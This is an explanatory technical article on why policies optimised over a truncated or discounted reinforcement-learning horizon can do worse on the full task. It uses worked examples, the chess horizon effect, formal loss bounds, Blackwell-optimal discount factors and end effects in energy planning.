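# Why a policy that is optimal over a short horizon can be worse over the whole task

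## What does it mean to optimise over a short horizon?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward often comes late. A game of chess has a result only when it ends, and a program that writes software may work for hours before anyone can test its code. Engineers therefore often train on a shorter stretch of the task, and leave out or approximate whatever comes after it. The horizon is the number of steps that count. A program can do as well as possible within a short horizon and still do badly on the whole task.

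### States, actions, rewards and returns

In a simple example, a warehouse robot stands in a corridor with enough battery charge for four moves. A small parcel worth 5 points lies one move to its left, and a large parcel worth 8 points lies four moves to its right, so the robot cannot fetch both.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here, it consists of where the robot is, how much charge it has and which parcels remain. An *action* is a choice available in that state, either one move left or one move right. A *reward* is the number the robot receives after each action: 5 for reaching the small parcel, 8 for reaching the large one and 0 for any other move. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "always go right". The *return* is the sum of the rewards, which is 8 for always going right and 5 for always going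 left.

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, under a given policy. "Expected" means averaged over chance, which matters when wheels slip or parcels vary. If the robot is two moves to the right of its start with two moves of charge left, the value of that state is 8 under "always go right" and 0 under "always go left". The *discount factor*, written gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a later reward once for each step of delay. With gamma at 0.9, the large parcel, which the robot reaches three steps after its first move, counts for 8 × 0.9³, or 5.83.

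Let T be the length of the whole task, π a policy, r(t) the reward at step t, and E the average over chance. The true objective adds up every reward:

J(π) = E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T − 1) ]

The truncated objective stops after the first h of them, where h is smaller than T:

J_h(π) = E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(h − 1) ]

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use "horizon reduction" for any procedure that replaces the full sum with an objective that depends only on segments of a fixed length shorter than the task. With h = 2, going left scores 5 and going right scores 0, so going left is the best policy under the truncated objective. It is also a *dominated policy*, because its true return from the start (5) is lower than that of another available policy (8). The loss here is 3, but Nidadala and Guthi construct a task in which it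 can be arbitrarily large.

### Why anyone shortens the horizon

Long tasks are noisy to learn from. Suppose a program gets each of a task's fifty steps right nine times in ten, and earns a single point at the end only if it made no mistakes. About one attempt in 200 earns the point, and the rest score zero, however far they got. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) contains a theorem that, with one reward at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update falls exponentially as the task gets longer, and the number of attempts needed to reach a given pass rate grows exponentially. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, attributes the large amount of current work on rewarding intermediate steps to this difficulty.

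Statisticians divide this kind of error into variance and bias. *Variance* is how much an estimate would move if one gathered the data again. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over any number of samples. If the large parcel holds 16 points half the time and nothing the other half, it is still worth 8 on average, but one trip to the right gives an estimate of 16 or 0. That estimate is off by 8 every time but correct on average, so it has high variance and no bias. Averaging a hundred trips reduces the typical error to 0.8. Counting only the first two rewards gives 0 on every trip, so that estimate has no variance but has a bias of −8, which no number of trips will remove. Accepting some bias in return for lower variance can still help when data are scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, study cases where a shorter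 horizon in training improves the result.

It is also hard to tell how much an early action contributed to the result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that language-model agents typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns per attempt. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Common training methods spread credit or blame for the final result evenly across the whole attempt, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Zhang gives an example in which an agent's action always matches some hidden condition and success always follows. Those observations are equally consistent with the action raising the average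 reward by a half or lowering it by a half. A two-step horizon doesn't resolve such cases, but it leaves only two actions to share the credit.

Training may also use a short horizon because the full task takes too long to run. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers, which can take more than 12 hours per attempt. They stopped each training attempt at a timeout (two hours, in their example), had another model grade the code written by then, and lengthened the timeout in stages. The staged training raised the agent's average score on PaperBench, a test of paper reproduction, from 55.92 to 62.59. However, grading at two hours favours work that looks good at that point, which may not be the best foundation for the rest of a 12-hour attempt. This is presumably one reason to keep extending the timeout.

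### Four practices with one name

"Shortening the horizon" can mean dropping later rewards, discounting them more heavily, replacing them with an estimate, or re-planning over a moving window. Only some of these practices change which policy is best. The scores below show the result of applying each one to the robot's first move, with the large parcel again worth a fixed 8 points.

| What counts | Going left | Going right | Choice |
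|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 5 | 8 | right |
| First two rewards only | 5 | 0 | left |
| All four, discounted at 0.9 | 5 | 5.83 | right |
| All four, discounted at 0.8 | 5 | 4.10 | left |
| First two plus an exact estimate of the rest | 5 | 8 | right |
| Moving window of two moves, nothing added at its end | 5 | 0 | left |

Optimising over a short horizon treats all rewards after the first h steps as zero. This changes the objective, so the policy that does best over the first h steps may not do best over all T.

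**Discounting more heavily** gradually reduces the weight of later rewards instead of cutting them off. As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − gamma) steps, where gamma is the discount factor, so a gamma of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Lowering gamma far enough can change which policy is best. For the robot, this happens at about 0.855. For this reason, Amit and colleagues distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which belongs to the task, from the guidance discount factor, which the learning algorithm uses.

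The two numbers often differ because training would otherwise be unstable. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learning with neural networks is generally much more stable with gamma below 1, even where the task itself has no discounting. In an experiment in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the learning algorithm failed with discount factors above 0.99, and as the factor fell below that, the agent became short-sighted and performed worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in adjusting the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. Larger discount factors covered more of the task but made learning less stable.

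**Bootstrapping** puts the learner's own estimate in place of rewards that it did not sample. The usual form is the *n-step return*, which for an undiscounted task is

r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(t + n − 1) + V(s(t + n))

Here V(s(t + n)) is the estimated value of the state the learner reaches after n steps. The whole sum is a *value target*, the number towards which training adjusts the estimate for the starting state. The objective still includes all the later rewards, through V, so if V is exact, the best policy is the same as for the whole task. A wrong V can still lead to a wrong choice. For example, if V were 4 instead of 8 for the state two moves to the right, the robot would go left.

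Researchers disagree about how to classify n-step returns. Nidadala and Guthi list them with truncated returns as examples of horizon reduction. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, also speak of reducing the horizon, but they note that one-step and n-step learning have the same optimal values, given optimal data that cover the whole task. On their account, n-step learning shortens the chain of estimates through which a late reward must pass to reach an early state, so errors have less room to build up. That seems the better description, since the sum above estimates the later rewards instead of omitting them. They call the length of this chain the value horizon and distinguish it from the policy horizon, which engineers can shorten by having one policy choose subgoals and another choose the actions that lead to them.

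**Re-planning over a moving window** means finding the best plan for the next h steps, carrying out only its first action, then moving the window forward one step and planning again. Late rewards eventually enter the window, but this helps only if they are still reachable by then. With a window of two moves, the robot sees the small parcel but not the large one, so it goes left. The large parcel is then five moves away, but the robot has charge for only three. Adding a *terminal value*, a number that represents all rewards after the end of the window, can restore the right choice if it is accurate enough.

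### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programs were an early example of planning over a moving window, and of the errors it can cause. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one player). It scores the positions at that depth with a formula called a static evaluation function, and uses the score as a terminal value. It then plays the first move of the best line and searches again after the opponent's reply. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Hans Berliner (1973) used the name *horizon effect* for the errors that arise when a program stops searching at an arbitrary point and relies on such a formula.

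Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, works through a three-ply search in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which retells the example, remarks that any human player can see the bishop is lost. If White retreats the bishop, Black advances a pawn and the score reflects the loss. But White can first push a different pawn to attack a knight. Black's best answer is to take that pawn, and White then retreats the bishop on the third and last ply. The program checks only for captures when it scores this position, finds none that wins the bishop, and treats it as safe. White has lost a pawn and the bishop is no better off. On the next turn the search detects the same threat again and finds another delaying move, such as giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go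 from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

A program can also pursue a gain that will not last. In another of Berliner's positions, White wants a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. If White first exchanges pawns and then rooks, the knight reaches the square on the fifth ply, so a five-ply search counts the gain but not the pawn's reply. One turn later, the search reaches two plies further into the game and reveals the error, but White has already exchanged pawns and cannot undo it.

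Programmers tried to solve the problem by extending the search, in some cases before Berliner had named it. Shannon in 1950 and Turing in 1953 had already advised scoring only quiet positions. Quiescence search does this by following captures and other forcing moves beyond the fixed depth until the position settles. The trapped bishop shows how much the result depends on which moves it includes. Greenblatt's 1967 program searched each new best line two plies further to check that its advantage would hold. This exposes a threat that takes one move, as in the bishop example, but can miss one that takes two or more. Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon did not adequately solve the problem. His own program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules to the main search as to the extension, so that a line could end where the position settled. It regularly searched to ten plies, compared with five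 for the best programs of the day, and solved some deep tactical problems, but it played whole games rather poorly.

In 1988 Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu added singular extensions, which search further wherever one move is clearly better than all the alternatives. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* still lists the horizon effect as an unresolved defect, and gives a position in which even eight plies may not be enough. A white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal, and Black blocks the line with one pawn after another. The search ends after Black has lost four pawns, just before White captures the queen.

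## How can a policy win on every short segment and lose overall?

A chess game has too many possible lines of play for anyone to write them all out and see exactly where a short search went wrong. The same error occurs in a task with only five decisions, which is small enough to work through in full.

### Five decisions and a delayed penalty

At each of five decisions, an agent takes either a quick action, which gives a reward of 1, or a patient action, which gives 0. After the last decision, it receives a sixth reward, which is −20 if it ever took the quick action and 0 otherwise. The state therefore has to include whether the agent has taken a quick action yet and how many decisions remain.

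Always taking the quick action earns 5 − 20 = −15 over the whole task, and always taking the patient action earns 0. Suppose the agent counts only the next three of the six rewards, so that T = 6 and h = 3. At the start, three quick actions score 3 and three patient actions score 0, so the quick action looks better. A somewhat longer horizon makes it look better still, because the quick policy leads by 4 points when four rewards count and by 5 when five count. It falls behind only when all six count, and then by 15 points.

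Re-planning at every step does not help either. For each possible next action, the table shows the best total the agent can reach within a moving window of three rewards.

| Decision | Rewards in the window | Best total if quick now | Best total if patient now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 | quick |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 2 | quick |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 | 2 | quick |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | −18 | −19 | quick |
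| 5 | 5 and 6 | −19 | −20 | quick |

The penalty enters the window at decision 4. By then the agent has taken three quick actions and will lose 20 points whatever it does, so it is right to collect the extra point. It made its mistake at decision 1, when the penalty lay three rewards beyond the end of the window.

After one quick action, switching back to patient actions lowers the return. One quick action followed by four patient ones earns −19, and each patient action replaced by a quick one adds a point, up to −15 for five quick actions. The better policy is therefore hard to find through small changes, even for someone who measures the whole task. Changing any one of five quick actions to a patient one lowers the true return from −15 to −16, and the return reaches 0 only when all five are patient.

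### Which segments does the quick policy win?

In a caption to their general version of this task, Nidadala and Guthi describe the quick actions as earning more on every segment of the shortened length. But the six rewards here divide into two segments of three, and a policy that earned more on both would also earn more in total. If each policy follows its own path, the quick policy earns more than the patient policy on the first segment (3 versus 0) and less on the second (−18 versus 0).

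It wins if the comparison starts both options from the same state, which is what a planner does when it chooses its next action. There are then two kinds of segment on which quick actions come out ahead:

- segments that end before the penalty, such as rewards 1 to 3, where quick actions score 3 and patient actions 0
- segments that start after the first quick action, such as rewards 4 to 6, where quick actions score −18 and patient actions −20.

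Quick actions lose only on a segment that starts before any quick action and includes the penalty. If the agent had been patient for three decisions, it would face such a segment at decision 4. Patience would score 0 and the best plan with a quick action would score −19 or −18, so even a three-reward window would be long enough for the agent to choose correctly. But the agent never reaches that segment, because optimizing over the earlier windows leads it to take a quick action first.

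### The general proof

Nidadala and Guthi's Proposition 2 extends the example to any horizon. There are h decisions, each paying 1 for the quick action and 0 for the patient one. A penalty of M, larger than h, follows if the agent ever took the quick action. (They write H for a slightly different quantity: their truncated sum has H + 1 rewards, which is h here.) The truncated objective counts the h decisions and leaves out the penalty:

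J_h(always quick) = h  and  J_h(always patient) = 0

Each decision can add at most 1 to this total, so no policy scores more than h, and always quick is optimal. The true objective includes the penalty:

J(always quick) = h − M  and  J(always patient) = 0

Since M is larger than h, the always-quick policy has a negative true return, and the always-patient policy beats it by M − h. Increasing M widens this gap without limit and leaves J_h unchanged. Nidadala and Guthi conclude that a policy can be optimal under the truncated objective and "arbitrarily suboptimal" under the true one.

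The loss can be arbitrarily large only if the penalty, M, has no upper limit. Dividing every reward in the task by M changes the units but not the ranking of the policies. The penalty becomes 1, each quick action gives a reward of 1/M, and the loss becomes 1 − h/M, which stays below 1 however large M is. The loss can therefore be enormous compared with the short-term gain, but a single penalty of limited size can cause only a limited loss.

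Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove a similar result that relies on the same freedom. Their agent chooses whichever action has the higher immediate score, and they place a reward of M behind the other action. They also prove a result for rewards of limited size, in which the loss comes from many separate mistakes. If R is the largest size of any single reward, there are tasks where a planner with a moving window of h rewards loses at least

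R × ⌊(T − 1)/(h + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With T = 101, h = 4 and R = 1, the loss is 20. The task behind this number consists of 20 choices in a row. After each choice come four steps without reward, and then a fifth step that pays 1 if the choice was good and 0 if it was bad. Within a window of four rewards both options score 0, and the planner breaks ties in favour of the bad one. It therefore makes the wrong choice 20 times. The window does move forward to include each reward, but only after the choice that determines it.

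The same error can occur without ties. A bonus of 0.01 for each bad choice would cause it, and would reduce the loss only from 20 to 19.8.

### What the failure needs

The failure in the five-decision task comes from the combination of a gain inside the window, a larger loss outside it, and an early action that the agent cannot undo. Removing any one of these prevents the failure for an agent with a moving window.

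Without the gain, the agent would have no reason to prefer the quick action. If that action's reward were −0.1 instead of 1, the agent would be patient from the start and earn 0. If the reward were 0, the two actions would tie at decision 1, and the outcome would depend on how the agent breaks ties, as in Wang and colleagues' proof.

The short-window policy loses overall only if the penalty is larger than everything the agent gains by incurring it and falls outside the window. With a penalty of 4 instead of 20, always quick earns 5 − 4 = 1, which is the best possible result, so the short window leads to the right policy. If the penalty arrived one step after the first quick action, the agent would count the penalty whenever it considered starting quick actions, and it would stay patient.

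Finally, suppose a patient action cancels the effect of earlier quick ones, so that the penalty depends only on decision 5. The agent takes quick actions at decisions 1 to 3, as before. At decision 4 the penalty enters the window, and the best plan is to take one more quick action and then a patient one. The agent does so and earns 4, the maximum in this version of the task. The short window is harmless here because the agent learns of the penalty while it can still avoid it.

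This rescue depends on re-planning, because being able to undo an action helps only if something prompts the agent to do so in time. Suppose a designer optimises the first three rewards once, obtains the rule "always take the quick action" and applies it to the end. The agent still takes a quick action at decision 5 and earns −15, even though it could have avoided the penalty.

The penalty for undoing actions also matters. Suppose cancelling the earlier quick actions reduces the total by 10. At decision 5 the agent will still cancel them, since losing 10 is better than losing 20, and its total is 4 − 10 = −6. Always patient earns 0, so the agent again does worse overall, even though no action in the task is strictly irreversible. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) develops this point for planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes. Earlier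 work mostly examined whether an agent could return to its previous state. The paper adds a limit on the cost of returning, and proposes that an agent consult a human before acting if it has no reliable way to return within that limit.

Wang and colleagues looked for early commitments of this kind in language-model agents. The agents answered questions by following links between entities in a graph of facts, one link at a time. Every graph contained a path to a correct answer. The researchers added traps, which were first moves that had the best immediate score but led to a poor part of the graph. They compared four ways of choosing a move, using LLaMA 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, in most tests.

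| How the agent chose its moves | Took the trap at the first move | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by immediate scores, and it chose the traps even more often than the simplest method did. Lookahead simulates a few moves ahead before choosing. FLARE, Wang and colleagues' method, does this more thoroughly, uses the results to revise its estimate of the first move, and plans again after every step. All the strategies compared did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. This is good evidence that the first move caused most of the difference.

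The researchers built the traps on purpose, so the trap rates don't measure how common such situations are in ordinary work. As the last column shows, agents that looked ahead recovered from their first error about four or five times as often as agents that followed the immediate score. At least some of these errors were therefore reversible, but the latter agents mostly failed to recover. Whether an action is irreversible in practice can depend on the policy.

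### When the data cannot tell good actions from bad

Nidadala and Guthi's paper is about offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. The records in their penalty task mostly show quick actions, but the proof of Proposition 2 doesn't depend on this. Even someone who knew every rule of the task and maximised J_h exactly would choose the same bad policy.

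Their other two examples do depend on the records. In one, the agent starts by going left or right. Either way it passes along a corridor with no further choices, and at the end it earns 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The learner trains on short segments cut from the records. These segments begin after the first choice and stop before the final reward, so they all look the same. No method that relies only on them can guarantee that the agent will go left, even with unlimited data and a perfect learning algorithm.

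In the remaining example, left and right lead to different corridors, so a full description of the state would show which way the agent went. But the learner uses a simplified description that gives matching positions in the two corridors the same features, and the positions that would reveal the difference lie beyond the end of every segment. The two choices therefore again produce identical segments, even though their values differ.

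Nidadala and Guthi treat all three examples as failures of *H-sufficiency*, roughly the condition that short segments contain enough information to identify the best policy, but the errors are quite different. In the corridor examples, the learner has no basis for a preference, and a random choice would be right half the time. In the penalty task, it prefers the wrong policy every time, by h points to 0.

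More data doesn't help in either case. In the corridors, each new segment duplicates segments the learner already has. In the penalty task, more data makes the estimate of J_h more precise, but J_h is the wrong quantity to maximise. A learner with few records might choose the patient policy by accident, and more records would remove that chance.

The remedies also differ. In the corridor examples, the learner needs records that connect the first choice with the final reward, which longer segments would provide if they included both. In the penalty task, the full records may already contain the −20, but the learner has to count it or use an accurate estimate of later rewards in its place. Nidadala and Guthi note that the usual precautions in offline learning address a separate problem. Many of these methods steer a program away from actions that are rare in its data. Here the rare action is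 the patient one, so these methods would, if anything, push the program further towards the quick policy.

### Endless postponement

A short horizon can also cause the opposite mistake, in which an agent never commits to anything. Suppose an agent may stop at any step t, starting from t = 0, and receives t + 1 points when it does. Until then it receives nothing. The true return discounts by 0.9 per step, so stopping at step t is worth

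0.9^t × (t + 1)

This rises from 1 at step 0 to about 3.87 at steps 8 and 9, then falls, so the best policy is to stop at either step.

Now the agent plans over a moving window of two rewards, with no discounting inside it. At step 0 it can stop for 1 point, or wait and stop at step 1 for 2 points, so it waits. At step 1 it compares 2 points with 3 and waits again. At every step, the best plan within the window is to wait and stop one step later. The agent carries out only the waiting part of each plan, so it never stops and earns 0.

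*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of the same kind with rewards that stay below 1. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent with a two-step window postpones stopping forever and receives nothing, while an agent that discounts by a constant factor per step eventually stops. With a factor of 0.9, it stops at the third step and receives 3/4.

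A longer window would not fix this. With 100 undiscounted rewards in the window, the agent always plans to stop at the last of them, but the window moves forward with each step, so it never stops. Discounting inside the window does fix the problem, at least in these examples. With the true factor of 0.9, the two-step agent in the first example compares t + 1 with 0.9 × (t + 2). Waiting is better before step 8, and at step 8 the two are equal. The agent therefore stops at step 8 or 9, which is optimal, even though it still looks only two steps ahead.

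Lattimore and Hutter explain the problem through *time consistency*. An agent is time-consistent if, whatever the task, it never changes its plan merely because time has passed. They prove that this holds exactly when the agent's weights on future rewards at a later step are its old weights multiplied by one positive constant. A two-step window is inconsistent because it gives the rewards at steps 1 and 2 weights of 1 and 0 at step 0, then 1 and 1 at step 1, and no single constant turns the first pair into the second. Discounting at 0.9 is consistent because the weights are 0.9 and 0.81 at step 0, then 1 and 0.9 at step 1, which is the first pair divided by 0.9. Counting all rewards up to a fixed date is also consistent, because the date does not move.

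A consistent agent avoids endless re-planning but can still commit early to a bad plan. In the five-decision task, an agent that counts only the first three rewards and never moves its window is consistent, but it takes the three quick actions it planned and incurs the penalty.

An agent that knows its preferences will shift can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning because their preferences will be different by evening. They model such an agent as a series of players, one for each step, who each choose one action and anticipate what later players will do. In the stopping task where stopping at step t gives t + 1 points, waiting makes sense only if the next player will stop, since anything later is outside the window. The players can therefore settle on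 stopping at every odd-numbered step or every even-numbered step. The player at step 0 does better under the odd-numbered plan, in which it waits and the next player stops and collects 2 points. The true value of this plan is 1.8, which is better than 0 but less than half the value of the best policy.

Hyperbolic discounting, like a fixed window, can cause postponement. It divides each reward by 1 plus a constant times the reward's delay, and economists often use it to model human impatience. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated a hyperbolic agent that could take 4 points immediately or follow a six-step route to 1,000 points. Always following the route earned 33,000 points over 200 steps. With the constant at 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points now and start the route at the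 next step, so it never started the route and finished with 792 points.

This happened at only one of the eleven settings Lamont and colleagues tried. The agent also became far-sighted when the constant was above 1.8, although a larger constant should make it more short-sighted according to their formula. The simulation illustrates postponement, but the particular number probably means little.

Lattimore and Hutter say that serious cases seem rare in programs that play games, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing while a player waits. Early chess programs had a related fault, but their delaying moves put off a loss rather than a gain.

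## When is a short horizon long enough?

A short horizon is safe if nothing after it can change which policy is best. It is nearly safe if the later rewards are too small to matter much. A designer who knows the maximum size of a single reward can calculate, without solving the task, the most reward that using a given horizon could lose.

### Limits on the loss

Suppose every reward lies between −R and R. The true return of a policy is the sum of its first h rewards plus a tail made up of the rest:

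J(π) = J_h(π) + tail(π)

Let π_h be the policy that maximises the first h rewards and π* the best policy for the whole task. The loss from using π_h is

J(π*) − J(π_h) = [J_h(π*) − J_h(π_h)] + [tail(π*) − tail(π_h)]

The first bracket is never positive, because no policy beats π_h on the first h rewards. The tail contains T − h rewards, so it lies between −(T − h)R and (T − h)R, and two tails can differ by at most twice that. The loss is therefore at most

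2(T − h)R

The loss reaches this limit in some tasks, such as one where the first choice is followed by h rewards of zero, after which one option earns R at every step and the other earns −R. In most tasks, the loss is well below the limit. In the five-decision task with h = 3, for example, the limit is 2 × 3 × 20 = 120 and the actual loss is 15. The limit falls slowly as the window grows. In a task of 1,000 steps with R = 1, the limit is still 200 with a window of 900 rewards.

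Discounting helps much more, even if the task never ends. The tail is then at most R(γ^h + γ^(h+1) + …), which adds up to Rγ^h/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most

2Rγ^h/(1 − γ)

With gamma at 0.99 and R = 1, the limit on the loss is about 73 points for a window of 100 rewards and about 0.009 for a window of 1,000. A loss of 73 would be large, since two policies in such a task can differ by at most 200 points. The rule of thumb 1/(1 − gamma) gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, but about 37% of the total discount weight lies beyond that point. Bringing the limit below 1 point takes a window of 528 rewards, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 229 more.

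The argument needs a cap on each reward. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) uses the same sum to show that the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ) when no reward exceeds 1. The paper's analysis assumes only that the total stays within a known range, and allows single rewards of any size. That assumption is not enough here, because with γ at 0.99, one reward of about 2.3 million at step 1,000 is worth 100 points at the start, and a window covering steps 0 to 999 misses it.

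Both limits apply to an agent that optimises the first h rewards once, and they hold whatever it does afterwards. An agent with a moving window can make a new mistake at every step. Each choice can cost it up to 2Rγ^h/(1 − γ), and the discounted sum of these costs is at most

2Rγ^h/(1 − γ)²

With gamma = 0.99 and R = 1, this bound is about 0.86 for a window of 1,000 rewards. For a window of 100, it is more than 7,000, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 200. The calculation assumes the worst at every step, but an agent that re-plans can often correct its earlier choices, so a large bound doesn't mean that re-planning does harm.

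### Discount factors above which the best policy stops changing

A small loss is sometimes good enough, but a designer may want to know when discounting causes no loss. That question has an exact answer in every task with finitely many states and actions.

In the five-decision task, any policy that takes one quick action does best to take all five, so only two policies matter. Always patient earns 0 at every discount factor, and always quick earns

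1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ − 20γ⁵

The two policies have equal discounted returns when gamma is about 0.665. Below that value the quick policy is better, and above it the patient policy is better, up to a gamma of 1. By the rule of thumb, a gamma of 0.665 corresponds to an effective horizon of only three steps. But a strict cutoff after three or even five rewards gives the wrong policy, because it leaves out the penalty in the sixth reward. When gamma is 0.665, that penalty still counts for about 2.6 points, just enough to cancel the discounted gains.

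A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite task has one. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the proof in two steps in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. First, for any two policies and any starting state, the difference between their values is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, gamma. Such a ratio is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points, so the ranking of the two policies can change only finitely many times as gamma increases. Second, there are only finitely many policies to compare, because it is enough to consider those that always take the same action in the same state. Above some gamma less than 1, the ranking of these policies therefore never changes.

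Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold the Blackwell discount factor. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule out that a policy optimal at one high gamma stops being optimal at higher values. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that this cannot happen above the threshold, so solving the task at any one such gamma is enough. They also show how to calculate a gamma that is safely above the threshold from the task's description, provided that all its rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The threshold is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and a theorem gives a minimum distance between two such roots, so the threshold must be at least that far below 1. Earlier results of this kind needed restrictions on the task, such as actions with fully predictable outcomes.

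The calculation requires a complete description of the task, which a learning program usually lacks. The guaranteed minimum distance between roots is also tiny for large polynomials, so the safe discount factor is likely to be far closer to 1 than anyone would use in training. Even the true threshold can be very high because of a trivial difference in reward. If an agent can take 1 point now or 1.001 points ten steps later, the threshold is about 0.9999. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 takes the 1 point and loses only a thousandth of a point.

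In other tasks, setting gamma below the threshold can reduce the success rate. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the threshold also exists for tasks of fixed length when the learner chooses from a finite set of policies. In a task like their example, one policy always reaches the goal, at the third or fourth step with equal chance. Another gets there at the second step but succeeds only 80% of the time. Discounting favors the reliable policy if gamma is above 0.86 and the faster one if gamma is below it. They also show that above the threshold, the best policy has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest average route to success. They use this result to shorten the reasoning of language models without making their answers less accurate.

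### When the first action of a finite plan is right

Many planners never need the whole policy at once. An electricity company has to decide what to build this year, but it can leave next year's decision until next year. It will keep building and replacing power stations indefinitely, but its computer model has to stop at some date. Operations researchers call the distortions caused by this cutoff *end effects*.

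*Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews how energy models deal with end effects, the distortions caused by ignoring what happens after the horizon. Near the end of its horizon, a model counts the full cost of a new wind farm but only a few years of its benefits. It therefore tends to favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run. The *decision horizon* is the shortest planning period that guarantees that end effects do not alter the first decision, though they may still alter later ones.

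Without discounting, there may be no such horizon. Suppose a company must choose between two machines that pay as follows:

| Number of rewards counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A, reward at each step | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine B, reward at each step | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Machine A, total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Machine B, total | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

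If the pattern continues forever, machine A leads when the plan has an odd number of steps, and machine B leads when it has an even number. Adding a step therefore changes which machine leads, however long the plan already is.

With any discounting, A has the higher return over an infinite horizon, by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). When γ is 0.9, the difference is about 0.05 points. Planning over 28 rewards still leads to B, but planning over 29 or more always leads to A. When γ is 0.99, the decision horizon is 527 rewards, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

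A planner can sometimes tell that the horizon is long enough without solving the endless problem. Rewards after the window can raise or lower the value of each first action by at most Rγ^h/(1 − γ). So if the best first action leads every other one by more than 2Rγ^h/(1 − γ) within the window, later rewards can't change which is best. For the two machines at gamma 0.9, where R = 2, the shortest window that passes this test is 63 rewards, about twice the true decision horizon. If two first actions tie for best in the endless problem, no window passes the test, though either choice is right.

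A planner could make a shorter plan pass by discounting more, but the plan would then solve a problem in which the distant future matters less. That may not be the problem the company or government wanted to solve. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues note that a cost of €1,000 in 2050, seen from 2010, counts as €671 at a discount rate of 1% a year and €22 at 10%. In energy models, higher rates often delay emissions cuts.

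Physical limits can also make a short plan sufficient. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) study batteries used to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. A fast battery can fill and empty within a few hours. If this evening's price is high enough to make emptying the battery worthwhile under any sensible plan, later prices cannot affect what it should do now. Forecasts beyond a certain horizon therefore make no difference, even if they are perfect. Slower storage, such as flow batteries or hydrogen, needs a longer plan. Many industrial studies use a 24-hour horizon and report that the choice of horizon hardly matters, which may be true mainly because they use fast batteries.

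A longer plan does no harm if forecasts are perfect, but it can when they are uncertain. The most profitable horizon may then be shorter than the one needed with perfect forecasts. In simulations, de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the most profitable horizon became shorter as forecasts became less reliable, for every type of battery they tried. Real market data showed the same broad trends. The result may be partly due to their planner, which treats each forecast as certain. A planner that allowed for errors in distant forecasts would benefit less from ignoring them.

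### Can anyone check the conditions in advance?

Nidadala and Guthi's conditions for shortening the horizon safely do not depend on discounting or on a cap on rewards, which makes them general but hard to check. A task and its records are *H-sufficient* if every policy that produces the same distribution of short segments as the optimal policy, from every starting step, also has the same true return. Checking this directly requires knowing the optimal policy and the true return, which means solving the full task and removes the need for a short horizon.

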